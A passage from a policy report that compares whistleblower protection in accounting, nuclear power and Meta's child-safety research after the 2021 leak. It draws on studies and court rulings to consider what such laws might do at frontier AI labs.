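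Stubben and Welch argue that if reports merely reflected a company's problems, companies with more reports would face more lawsuits. That is a fair point, but good management could still explain both more reports and fewer lawsuits. The draft found that companies with active hotlines were more profitable, and that those with weaker corporate governance used their hotlines less. Companies whose accruals suggested manipulation also used them less, either because their managers discouraged reports or because active hotlines prevent manipulation.

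The hotline reports are limited evidence about fraud because few of them concerned accounting. Stubben and Welch found that only 0.7% did, while 54.9% concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination. Hotlines may well help companies avoid harassment lawsuits but do little about deception by senior managers.

Reports about accounting also became a smaller share of the total after Dodd-Frank. This would happen if companies committed less fraud, but also if employees took their tips to the SEC or if fewer of them learned anything worth reporting. Managers have some reason to discourage such reports, since a hotline leaves a digital record that a court could later demand. The decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the share may have fallen simply because personnel complaints grew.

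### What auditors charge

Outside auditors judge how far to trust a company's controls and charge more when the work looks riskier. Lee found that audit fees fell by about 5%, or $27,000 on average, after companies came under the state acts. This was probably because better internal controls left auditors with less to do. By contrast, Kuang and colleagues found that fees were higher for companies that faced an actual allegation between 2004 and 2014, even when it turned out to be frivolous, though they rose more when it had substance.

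These findings are compatible because the general threat of whistleblowing may lead a company to improve its controls, whereas an actual allegation suggests to an auditor that something specific has gone wrong. The reduction in audit fees is less certain than the increase, however, because Berger and Lee's later study found no significant effect on fees.

Kuang and colleagues also interviewed seven auditors about how complaints reach them. One said that their firm checked clients' logbooks of internal complaints quarterly or semiannually. Audit fees began to rise in the year before an allegation reached a regulator, which suggests that auditors had already noticed some of the trouble. The interviewees said that companies probably filter what they tell auditors while a complaint is still internal. Even so, a manager who wants to hide accounting fraud has to hide it from an outside auditor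 who knows that the complaints exist.

### Giving employees a reason to stay quiet

Some firms appear to give employees a financial reason to stay silent about fraud. Stock options let employees buy shares at a fixed price, so they become valuable when the share price rises. An employee who exposes fraud may lower the share price and lose that gain. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies granted more options to ordinary staff while they were misreporting, compared both with control firms and with their own grants in other years. Companies that granted more options during these periods were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations. Fortune (2017) reports that the study covered 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, and that they issued 14% more options in the periods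 of alleged misconduct.

The timing is consistent with an attempt to buy silence but doesn't prove it. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published response, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and recommends research that rules out other explanations. For instance, a company with an inflated share price might grant options because employees value them highly and they require no cash. Most of the study period also came before Dodd-Frank, so the study can't show that whistleblower rewards caused companies to grant more options.

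Options may also change the kind of manipulation companies use. In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that companies managed their earnings more when ordinary employees received more options, but through real business decisions rather than accruals. For example, a company might cut research or maintenance to reach a profit target. This is often legal and leaves the books accurate, so a whistleblower has little to report. Holderness and colleagues weren't studying whistleblower laws, and they found that the link between options and earnings management was weaker where monitoring was more intense. Lee checked whether growth slowed after firms came under the state acts, which would be one sign of a shift toward real business decisions, and found no slowdown.

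Confidentiality agreements are a cheaper way to buy silence, and Wiedman and Zhu mention reports of companies using them to stop employees from going to the SEC. In a foreign bribery case, the Belgian brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev agreed to contact certain former employees of its US businesses and tell them that the company did not prohibit them from talking to the SEC.

### Moving the accountants

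The closest evidence that firms narrow access in response to a whistleblower law comes from Lin, Song and Wang (2025), in *Whistleblowing and Regulatory Arbitrage in Labor*. They studied companies with headquarters outside the United States and operations inside it. Accountants are well placed to notice fraud, and those in the United States are easier for the SEC to question and have legal protection that foreign colleagues often lack. A company that fears whistleblowers could therefore reduce its exposure by doing more of its accounting in other countries.

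Lin and colleagues used employment records from 2005 to 2015 to compare 965 foreign companies registered with the SEC, and so covered by its whistleblower programme, with 1,650 that were not registered. After 2010, the share of accountants working in the United States fell by 7% more at the registered companies. Nothing similar happened to their other US staff, their US sales or their acquisitions, so the companies were not simply leaving the country.

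The details fit a fear of whistleblowers fairly well. The shift was larger at companies that did business in more corrupt countries or depended more on the US market. It was also larger where foreign regulators had no agreement to share information with the SEC. Companies mostly avoided dismissing US accountants, who might have left with a grievance and a good knowledge of the books. They hired fewer new ones and kept more of their senior staff.

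The shift was small in absolute terms. The registered companies averaged about 26 accountants each in the United States, so a 7% cut means roughly two fewer people per company. The category also includes bookkeepers and payroll clerks, whose work companies often move abroad to save money. Cost alone would not easily explain why the change began when the SEC programme did, or why it was larger where regulators cooperated less. The study shows only where people worked, not what managers told them.

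The quality of these companies' financial reporting also declined, as measured by both accruals and the F-score, though Lin and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. US companies improved on similar measures over the same period. Lin and colleagues explain the difference with Nan and Zheng's model of rewards, in which stronger incentives help until managers find it better to withhold information. Foreign companies often have weaker governance, and they can move accounting work abroad more easily than US companies can. On this account, whether the law improved or worsened reporting depended on how easily a company could hide information.

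### From accounts to safety tests

A public company has to keep accounts whether or not they contain bad news. Its revenue should match what its customers paid, and an auditor checks the books against accounting rules that also apply to its competitors. An employee who sees the company book a sale too early can point to the rule it broke.

A lab usually has more freedom over its safety work than a company has over its accounts. It can often choose which dangers to test for and how hard to look, and it may stop testing once the results are good enough. An employee who thinks a model needed another month of tests may be right, but often has only a professional judgement to report. A lab can therefore avoid some bad results by not running the tests that would reveal them, while a company can't avoid producing revenue figures. This makes problems easier to hide in a lab than in an accounting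 department, so the same law would probably deter less misconduct and lead to more concealment.

Another difference is that much accounting fraud happens without the knowledge of top managers, who then have good reason to look for it. At a lab, senior people would probably make the decision to release a model despite a known weakness. They would not need better controls to find out about it, and they could decide who else saw the test results.

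The strongest estimates concern rewards, which AI whistleblower laws generally do not offer. Sarbanes-Oxley had protected whistleblowers in both of Berger and Lee's groups since 2002, so the 12 to 22% fall measures the effect of what Dodd-Frank added. Dodd-Frank mostly added rewards, though it also strengthened protection. Lee doubts that Sarbanes-Oxley gave employees enough reason to risk their careers, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* repeats the point. OSHA's high dismissal rate for complaints makes that doubt reasonable. Of these studies, only Wilde's isolates a period with protection and no SEC rewards, but it covers only what happens after somebody has complained.

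Protection without rewards may also provoke less secrecy, because the companies that Lin and colleagues studied moved their accountants after the SEC began to offer large payments. Protection might also achieve more in a lab than in an accounting department. Lee notes that most whistleblowers act for ethical reasons, and an employee who believes that a model could kill people may not need a payment to speak up. But labs often pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee could lose a lot of money by exposing a dangerous product, even if the lab never tried to buy their silence.

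Another difficulty is that companies took two to three years on average to respond to the state acts, according to Lee. A frontier lab can release several generations of models in that time, so a law that changed labs' conduct as slowly would take effect too late for some of those models.

The accounting studies also measure averages across hundreds or thousands of companies. If most companies report more honestly and a few hide their fraud better, investors as a whole probably still gain. There are only a handful of frontier labs, and if one hid a serious danger, it could do more harm than the others prevented by becoming more careful.

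## Nuclear power: protection combined with duties to record

Workers at US nuclear plants have had whistleblower protection without rewards since 1978, so the plants are closer to AI labs in this respect than the companies in the accounting studies are. But nuclear operators must keep detailed safety records, and government inspectors work at their plants. The records and inspectors make faults hard to hide and give operators a good reason to build internal reporting channels, but they have not reliably stopped managers from punishing workers who use those channels.

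### Section 211 and the record rules

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, whose current text is in the U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, bars employers from dismissing or otherwise penalising employees for reporting an alleged violation, refusing to break nuclear safety law, or testifying about it. Congress did not explicitly protect reports to one's own employer until 1992. Employees have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and must show that speaking up contributed to the employer's action. The employer can then win only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Employees who win can get their jobs back, with back pay, damages and legal costs.

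The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, enforces a parallel rule, 10 CFR 50.7. The Labor Department handles compensation for the employee, while the NRC can fine the operator or suspend its licence. The rule also bars employment agreements that discourage staff from going to the NRC. The NRC (2007) made clear that it could fine contractors too. Raising a concern does not make an employee immune from discipline for other reasons (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

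The same part of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, sets the record-keeping duties. Operators must keep enough records to show that they did safety work properly, including operating logs and test results. They must correct faults promptly and, for significant faults, document the cause and the remedy. Section 50.9 requires the information they give the NRC, or must keep for it, to be complete and accurate in all material respects.

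Suppose a safety valve fails a routine test. The licence sets how often the operator must test it, so managers can't avoid the bad result by skipping the test. To hide the failure, they would need someone to falsify the test record and perhaps the control room log, and they would have to hope that nobody had entered the fault in the corrective action programme, the plant's system for tracking problems. A false entry is itself a violation, and a whistleblower can tell an inspector where to find it. In the worked model, rules like these make concealment harder and more likely to fail.

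Managers therefore have more reason to want an internal reporting channel that works. The nuclear industry's version is called an employee concerns programme. Having a programme doesn't show that it works, and no NRC regulation requires one. Yet Dominion Energy's chief nuclear officer said that every nuclear plant has one, according to The Day's *Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2021), while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says only that some do.

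### How Millstone's channel failed

Millstone, a Connecticut plant with three reactors, had such an internal programme in the early 1990s, and employees still took an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC. An NRC case study describes an engineer who worried about the plant's spent fuel. He wrote to an executive that he was not satisfied with the company's answers and might "take definitive action, possibly with the NRC". Later he wrote that a company task force was not addressing his concerns, and he took them to both the internal programme and the NRC.

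In late 1995 NRC investigators found potential violations in refuelling and spent fuel cooling at Millstone Unit 1. Callan (1998), in *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3*, explains that these were departures from the plant's safety analysis report, which describes how the operator is supposed to run the plant. Because the operator had to put its safety commitments in writing, investigators could compare them with what it did.

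Unit 1 had already shut down for planned refuelling. The company shut the other two reactors in February and March 1996 after finding faults in their safety equipment. In June the NRC ruled that none of the three could restart without the commissioners' permission.

An NRC review group then examined ten years of complaints and found repeated retaliation and a workplace that did not tolerate dissent. Most of the employees' concerns had little safety significance, but a few were serious, according to the NRC's (1996) published summary. The company had documented its failings for five years without correcting them. Its own task force described the lack of trust between staff and managers in August 1991, and further internal and commissioned reports contained similar findings in 1995 and 1996.

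The group also criticised the NRC, where some staff saw allegations as a burden that kept them from more important work. The agency had set up a team in July 1993 to reassess how it protected whistleblowers, according to the NRC report, but the problems at Millstone continued. A firm has less to fear from whistleblowers if the regulator they go to is slow to respond.

Findings of retaliation against particular people took even longer. In April 1999 the NRC (1999) announced that the company had discriminated against three employees in 1993 and 1995. An independent team did not find enough evidence of discrimination in another case, which involved three dismissals in 1996. The NRC cited the company and a former vice president and reprimanded four other managers. It did not fine the company, because the company had since made extensive changes.

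### What Millstone had to show before restart

On 24 October 1996 the NRC made better treatment of employees a condition of restarting any reactor. Its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) required the company to submit a plan for handling safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an outside organisation to oversee it. The overseers would have free access to the site and report to the NRC and the company at the same time. If an employee brought them a safety concern but would not take it to the company or the NRC, the overseers had to forward it to the NRC.

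The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC checked the firm's finances and interviewed its team. The contract barred Little Harbor from working for the plant's owner for 12 months after the oversight ended, so that it would not write flattering reports in the hope of future business.

The company set itself four tests for restart:

- Employees are willing to raise concerns.
- Managers assess and resolve those concerns effectively.
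- The employee concerns programme deals with issues that other routes have not resolved.
- Line managers find and fix the parts of the plant where people are afraid to speak.

Little Harbor judged progress partly through structured interviews with a cross-section of workers, 239 in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. At first it found that the programme's staff were not following their own manual and that some employees had lost confidence in the staff. The company had three or four people working full time on the programme before the order and about 25 by April 1998. It also created a board of senior managers to review proposed disciplinary action for signs of retaliation before it took effect.

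That board was a response to an incident in the summer of 1997, when managers took action against two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Overseers were already on site, and their close supervision did not prevent the incident. However, the company decided within months that the action had been inappropriate and reversed it, whereas the NRC had needed years to rule on the earlier cases.

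In April 1998 Little Harbor judged the company acceptable on all four tests, and Unit 3 restarted in July, more than two years after it had closed. The NRC had also fined the company a then-record $2.1 million for safety problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted the owner, so the shutdown was a far heavier penalty than the fine. Equipment and design problems had kept the reactors closed, but after October 1996 the owner also had to convince the NRC that staff could speak freely, and it lost money every month it failed to do so.

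### What the allegation figures can show

Callan's report gives the best figures on how employees used the two channels during the recovery.

| Millstone | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Allegations received by the NRC | 71 | 74 |
| Share substantiated, among closed cases | 28% | 20% |
| Concerns received by the company | 96 | 199 |
| Share substantiated | 55% | 55% |

Reports inside the company doubled, and the share that the company found correct stayed the same. This suggests that the extra reports were not mostly trivial, although the company was judging complaints about itself. Allegations to the NRC hardly changed, so employees don't seem to have simply taken complaints to the company instead of the NRC.

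The NRC changed how it interpreted the number of allegations between 1996 and 1999. In 1996 it took the high number as a sign that the internal programme was failing. In 1998 its staff said that an even higher number did not by itself indicate a problem, because managers were now encouraging people to speak. The following January, *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (Travers, 1999) cited a fall in allegations as evidence of success. Each interpretation is reasonable, but the last two together would have let the NRC draw a favourable conclusion whether allegations rose or fell. Allegations could also have fallen because employees had given up, or because there was less repair work to complain about.

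The surveys have similar weaknesses. Workers' average rating of their managers, on a scale from 1 to 8, rose from 4.71 in November 1996 to 5.80 a year later. In another survey, 88% of those contacted said they would use the employee concerns programme again, but this left out anyone who had been too frightened to use it the first time. The company also reported that the number of groups with serious problems had fallen from 33 to nine, but it had stopped counting problems it caught early. NRC staff noticed the change and doubted that the number was still useful.

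This evidence does not isolate the effect of whistleblower protection. Section 211 and the record rules cover every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, so there is no plant with unprotected workers to compare with Millstone. Millstone also replaced key managers, retrained its staff and came under a special NRC office in the same period. Travers recommended ending the oversight but still saw "some fragility" in the improvements.

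### Acting on signs of fear

A regulator that waits for proof of retaliation will usually act too late, as the NRC did at Millstone. In a May 1996 policy statement, the NRC said it expects every operator to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees can raise concerns with managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation. The policy is not binding. When the NRC sees signs that part of a plant falls short, it can issue a public "chilled work environment letter" to describe the problem and ask for a plan to fix it. It does not have to show that anyone suffered retaliation.

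The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government, received a chilled work environment letter from the NRC about its Watts Bar plant on 23 March 2016. The NRC concluded in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016) that reactor operators feared retaliation and did not think managers were addressing their concerns. It had also heard that people outside the control room were improperly influencing the operators. The agency acted because of the operators' fear, as it had found no serious safety violations at that point.

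The NRC had begun its review in late 2015, using inspections, interviews and allegations. The TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017) adds that in January 2016 a complaint about the hostile atmosphere reached TVA's inspector general, who passed information to the NRC. TVA's managers could have acted sooner, because their own corrective action and employee concerns programmes had already picked up some warning signs.

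TVA also had a history of such trouble, and when the letter arrived it was still under an earlier NRC order about its treatment of employees at all three of its nuclear stations. It responded with 51 corrective actions, none of which concerned upper management, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Watts Bar Lacks a Proper Safety Culture*. The inspector general's report suggested that this gap might help explain why chilled environments kept recurring at TVA for a decade. After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued another order with a long list of changes, and it was still reviewing TVA's progress in October 2018, according to the Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant*.

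Watts Bar's allegation numbers had long been high. Its employees reported 54 concerns to the NRC from 2012 to 2015, the second-highest total in the country, according to *Watts Bar Leads the Nation With Most Nuclear Plant Safety Complaints* (2016). Twenty years earlier, the NRC (1997) had listed it among the five plants with the most allegations. But TVA was completing a new reactor there in both periods, and Callan notes that busy construction sites tend to have many allegations. The count also depends on workers' willingness to contact the NRC, so a plant where everyone was too afraid to do so would have no allegations from its workers.

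Interviews avoid part of this problem. At Sequoyah, another TVA plant, operators generally felt free to raise concerns, and all but one felt free to report nuclear safety issues, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General. The two plants had the same owner and legal protection, so the difference probably came from local managers or what had happened to colleagues who spoke up.

### An incomplete log

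People at Watts Bar kept inaccurate records despite the record rules. On 11 November 2015, as operators restarted a reactor, the water level moved outside its normal range in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. Under TVA's procedure, quoted in the NRC notice, operators were to stop when unsure and not let production or cost override safety. The NRC found that the operators failed to follow procedures and then did not properly record their actions in the control room log. Shift managers failed to check the log.

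Although the event was left out of the log, the NRC learned of it later that month and immediately began an inspection, according to the NRC's *Office of Investigations Report No. 2-2016-042 and Apparent Violations*. In 2020 it cited TVA for five violations and proposed penalties of $903,471. It proposed no penalty for the failure to make a cautious decision during the startup, so the whole sum was for the other violations, which included the failure to record the event.

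But this penalty came five years after the event, and the NRC's *Revised Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalty* (2021) cut it to $303,471. The NRC (2019) also proposed a $145,000 penalty because TVA had submitted incomplete and inaccurate information during the licensing of Watts Bar. TVA admitted doing so.

The NRC's *2020 Reactor Actions* (2020) describes a 2018 case in which four contractor supervisors found unauthorised ammunition inside a plant's protected area and deliberately did not tell security.

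### Retaliation is hard to punish

In August 2020 the NRC proposed a $606,942 penalty against TVA for retaliating against two people who had raised concerns about a chilled work environment. After a director accused them of harassing her, TVA investigated and put both on paid leave. One, a contractor, left for another job, and TVA dismissed the other.

NRC staff argued that any act that would deter a reasonable worker from speaking up should count as retaliation. The agency's licensing board rejected this in November 2021. Morgan Lewis' *NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Dismisses Violations of NRC's Anti-Retaliation Regulation* (2021) explains that, under the ruling, an internal complaint or investigation is not retaliation, and neither is paid leave by itself. The board also held that a concern must "definitively and specifically" involve safety to qualify for protection. It left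 open whether the worker's firing was retaliatory, but NRC staff withdrew the entire case five days later, before a hearing on that question.

An employer can therefore investigate a whistleblower and send them home on full pay without necessarily breaking the rule, even though this discourages colleagues from speaking up. Chilled work environment letters are useful partly because they let the NRC respond to that silence even when it can't prove retaliation.

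The fines are also small for large power companies. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Utility Dive that the civil penalties the NRC proposed across all the facilities it licenses totaled just over $200,000 a year on average from 2014 to 2018. Fines this small are unlikely to persuade managers to delay profitable work. At Millstone, the company overhauled its treatment of employees after the NRC made this a condition of restarting its reactors. At Watts Bar, where the NRC relied on letters, orders and fines, the problems recurred. The plants differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that section 211 works much better when the regulator can also stop the plant from operating.

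AI developers have few comparable duties to record what they find, and their work would be harder to stop than a reactor's. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, but a lab barred from releasing a model could still use it internally.

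## Meta's handling of safety research after the 2021 leak

Unlike a nuclear operator, a social media company can choose whether to study how its products affect children, and can stop if it dislikes the results. Meta, which was named Facebook until October 2021, had a large body of such research when an employee leaked part of it that autumn. Within weeks, the company restricted who could read about safety work. Former employees say its lawyers later controlled what researchers could ask and write. The leak clearly caused the first restrictions, but lawsuits may explain much of the later legal advice.

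### The leak and the first restrictions

Frances Haugen worked in Facebook's integrity division, whose work included platform safety and election interference. She copied internal documents and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories about them in September 2021. In one document, the company's researchers had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen identified herself publicly on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

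On 12 October the company told staff that it would limit who could view internal discussion groups on platform safety and election integrity, according to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*. These groups had been open to employees in general. In the announcement, an engineering director attributed the change to a rise in "Integrity-related leaks", which the director said people often took out of context, according to The Independent.

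Some employees objected that the new limits would not have stopped Haugen, who worked in the integrity division and would have kept her access. This is a good objection, because the company had reduced how many people could read about safety problems, but those who still could were the ones who knew the most about them. The limits might still have reduced how much a single leaker could collect, if each group was open only to its own team.

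The company also added a round of clearance for research reports and reportedly introduced new rules on sensitive topics six weeks after the leak. Senator Richard Blumenthal later described a "social issues protocol" that restricted research on suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking. Staff could reportedly make such research less risky by involving lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

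Fox Business' *Facebook’s pushback* reports that lobbyists told politicians and advocacy groups on the right that Haugen was trying to help the Democrats. Any employee thinking of following her could see that their own motives might be attacked too.

### What two former researchers told the Senate

Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified on 9 September 2025 at a Senate hearing on claims that Meta buried child safety research (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Hidden Harms*, 2025). Both had studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets, Savage until 2023 and Sattizahn until 2024. Five other current and former researchers joined their disclosure. The transcript is in Rev's *Meta Whistleblower Hearing*.

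Sattizahn said that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers or managers controlled research at every stage:

| Stage | Alleged control | Example from the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a study | Lawyers ruled out topics | Meta cancelled a project on users' ages without explanation, although its chief technology officer had approved it with more than $1 million |
| Writing the questions | Lawyers struck out questions that might reveal harm | After a survey found emotional and psychological harm to women, lawyers said it could not run again with those questions |
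| Collecting data | Lawyers required outside contractors, who could erase anything "too sensitive" | Meta told a team to delete its notes and recordings of an interview with a German family |
| Reporting | Lawyers removed slides and lines | Reports on children threatened with physical harm left out the emotional damage |
| Sharing | Managers closed off sensitive work | Sattizahn could no longer take safety data to colleagues on other products |

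The German interview is the most serious example. A boy told the researchers that strangers in VR had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was about eight or nine, and had asked him for nude photos. Sattizahn believed Meta had commissioned the research to show that its headsets were safe, because it was about to resume selling them in Germany.

An ordinary privacy rule required researchers to delete the data behind their reports within 90 days to protect the people they had studied. Sattizahn said this meant that if a lawyer cut a finding from a report, nobody could recover it once the data was deleted.

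Sattizahn testified that his lawyers told him dozens of times that certain data was too risky to have, because an outside audit would show that Meta knew about the harm. Savage said a lawyer reviewed her reports so that they would not create risk for Meta if they became public.

Meta also had a reason unrelated to Haugen to avoid some facts. The US children's privacy law, in force long before her leak, restricts companies from knowingly collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Savage said that if Meta acknowledged how many of these children used its headsets, it would have to remove them and report fewer users to shareholders. Arlen described this disincentive to self-monitoring.

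Blumenthal read out a Meta lawyer's advice, which *The Washington Post* had reported the day before. In 2023, after parents in a study complained that an age-checking tool did not work, the lawyer told a researcher that they could not destroy the answers they already had but could collect fewer or none in future. On another occasion, the lawyer suggested wording a question so that participants would not volunteer information about users under 13. The duty to preserve evidence covered the existing answers but did not require Meta to keep asking the question.

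According to Sattizahn, Meta also became more wary of leaving a record of who had seen the research. When he joined in 2018, researchers prepared slides for reviews knowing that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, would attend. After 2021, managers told them only that sensitive work had gone up to "leadership", explaining that they didn't want a trail showing that Zuckerberg had reviewed it.

Both witnesses spoke under oath, supplied documents and agreed with each other on the main points. But no lawyer for Meta cross-examined them, and several of the senators were promoting a child safety bill that Meta opposed. Meta had also dismissed Sattizahn. Senator Chuck Grassley said the dismissal came after years of good reviews and six months after Sattizahn raised concerns about children's privacy. It may have been retaliation, and may also have left him with a grievance.

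### Meta's denial

In a statement that Blumenthal read to the hearing, Meta called the allegations a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it stood by its research team's work. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed to about 180 studies on subjects including harm to young people.

If the figure of 180 studies is right, Meta did not stop studying these subjects altogether. But the figure would include a study even if a lawyer had removed its most important question. Sattizahn argued that Meta needed some research to show regulators a paper trail. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need the proposals Meta rejected, the early drafts of those it approved, and the same records from before 2021. Senators at the hearing said they would ask Meta for its research and its research policies.

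### The District of Columbia ruling

Some of the lawyers' advice has come out in court. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it broke consumer protection law. While exchanging evidence, Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed what lawyers had told them. It then demanded the documents back, claiming attorney-client privilege.

On 23 October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that Meta could not use the privilege to take them back. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* dates the documents between 12 November 2022 and 7 July 2023 and describes them as follows:

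- In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were at their stage of development. The lawyers' reason was that government enforcers investigating Meta could use it.
- In another, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, because of the risk from lawsuits.
- The last recounts legal advice on a presentation for executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

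Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. She rejected two of the District's arguments: that Meta had described the documents too poorly to claim privilege, and that it had given up the privilege by discussing the same subjects in public, for instance when an executive denied in October 2021 that Meta buried research it disliked.

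Williams agreed that the crime-fraud exception applied. Under this exception, attorney-client privilege does not protect communications that help a client commit a crime or fraud. The District's courts extend the exception to other misconduct that is fundamentally at odds with a fair legal process. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability in related federal lawsuits.

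Probable cause requires only a reasonable belief, which is much less than proof. Williams added in a footnote that she was not asked to decide whether Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct. Meta did not dispute that the messages were genuine, so they are good evidence of what researchers thought their lawyers wanted. They are weaker evidence that anyone altered the research. In Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, a Meta spokesperson calls the discussions routine and says no research findings were deleted or destroyed.

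Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026, accusing the company of using "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*).

### The same documents in California

A week later, a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents, Field (2026) reported in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The court agreed that advice to destroy evidence would lose its protection but found no such advice, according to Berman (2026) in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*.

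The first two documents concerned a possible change to the proposal for a study called MYST, though according to one message the wording "ultimately" stayed the same. The third was about redesigning that study, and the fourth was about edits to a slide deck, which Meta did make. Meta confirmed that it still had all the earlier versions, and the court ordered it to produce them so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. If those versions turned out not to exist, the plaintiffs could raise the exception again.

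The two courts applied different law. The federal judge also considered sworn statements from the employees, which Williams declined to do, so the federal ruling is the better guide to what happened to these documents. The ruling doesn't contradict Sattizahn's account of the German interview, which concerned different research.

Three days after the federal ruling, a state court in Los Angeles also declined to apply the exception. It held that the privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

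That rule protects finished work much better than work not yet done. Anyone can compare two versions of a slide deck, but if lawyers persuade researchers to leave out a question, no earlier version contains the answer. A lawyer at a frontier lab could likewise advise against running a dangerous-capability test, and under the Los Angeles ruling that advice would normally stay secret.

### The appeal and the business groups' objections

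Meta asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that corrects a lower court before a case is over. The court refused on 16 July 2026. It held that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the largest US business federation. That standard is much harder to meet than the one in an ordinary appeal, so the refusal does not mean the appeal judges agreed with her.

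The Chamber had supported Meta together with NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that companies constantly ask lawyers how to reduce the risk of being sued. The two groups said a rule against "obfuscating" liability might cover nearly all such advice, because almost any of it could make a later case against the company harder to prove. For example, a lawyer may warn an employee not to write "this is negligence" when the employee is only guessing. The groups also objected that Williams had found no destroyed evidence and had not explained how the advice helped Meta deceive consumers.

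These objections to the breadth of the ruling are reasonable. Lawyers need to tell clients unwelcome things in private, and some of that advice prevents harm. But the messages Williams described concerned removing evidence of what the company knew and blocking research, which goes beyond careful wording.

The groups also warned that companies unsure of the privilege may stop asking lawyers for advice and "self-censor" what they write. This chilling effect on records is plausible, but a reliable privilege doesn't prevent it. The brief itself cites legal guidance advising companies to have managers and employees stop writing memos about a dispute. If courts make it harder to withhold research as privileged, some firms will probably write less, but many lawyers already advise them to do so.

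### The leak or the lawsuits?

The dates suggest that Meta was responding to more than one threat:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September–October 2021 | The press publishes Haugen's documents, and she testifies |
| 12 October 2021 | Meta limits access to safety and election groups |
| About six weeks after the leak | New rules on sensitive research reportedly take effect |
| By 6 October 2022 | A federal court is handling the lawsuits over teenagers' mental health together |
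| 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023 | Researchers write the four disputed documents |
| October and December 2023 | The District of Columbia and New Mexico sue |

Meta limited access nine days after Haugen went public, citing leaks. The disputed advice came more than a year later, soon after the federal lawsuits were combined, and it referred to enforcers and litigation. A company facing that many lawsuits would probably have received similar advice without a leak.

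Meta's methods support the same conclusion. Its early restrictions were suited to stopping leaks, since closing a discussion group makes leaks harder but does nothing against a court order to produce documents. The later legal advice was suited to limiting what plaintiffs could use, since privilege can keep a document out of court but can't stop an employee from photographing it. Not collecting data protects a company against both leaks and use of the data in court.

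The lawsuits can't explain everything, though. Sattizahn said that lawyers and managers already had complete control of his research when he moved to VR in early 2022, months before the federal cases were combined. Savage also described a sudden clampdown after Haugen's leak, which managers said would protect researchers from being part of future leaks. The leak also probably led to some of the lawsuits that later worried the lawyers, because Haugen's documents showed regulators and plaintiffs what Meta's researchers had found.

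Other social media companies faced similar lawsuits without a leak on this scale. If their lawyers restricted research in the same way, the leak would be a weaker explanation for Meta's restrictions. Sattizahn told the Senate that this deference to lawyers was "pure Meta", but he was relying on his own time at Sony and on what people at other companies had told him. Judges have criticised Google, too, for its use of legal privilege and chat messages.

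The case also provides little evidence about the effect of whistleblower protection, because US whistleblower law did not change in October 2021. Meta came to think another leak was more likely, which the worked model represents as an increase in q, the chance that any one employee talks. A new protection law would have the same effect only if managers believed it made employees more willing to talk.

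### Safety measures after 2021

Meta has also made its products safer for teenagers since the leak. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) credits it with "significant improvements to adolescent protections" during the lawsuit, which began in December 2023. Meta introduced special accounts for teenagers, blurred images it suspected contained nudity, and warned teenagers about possible sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of them. The court ordered Meta to keep these measures.

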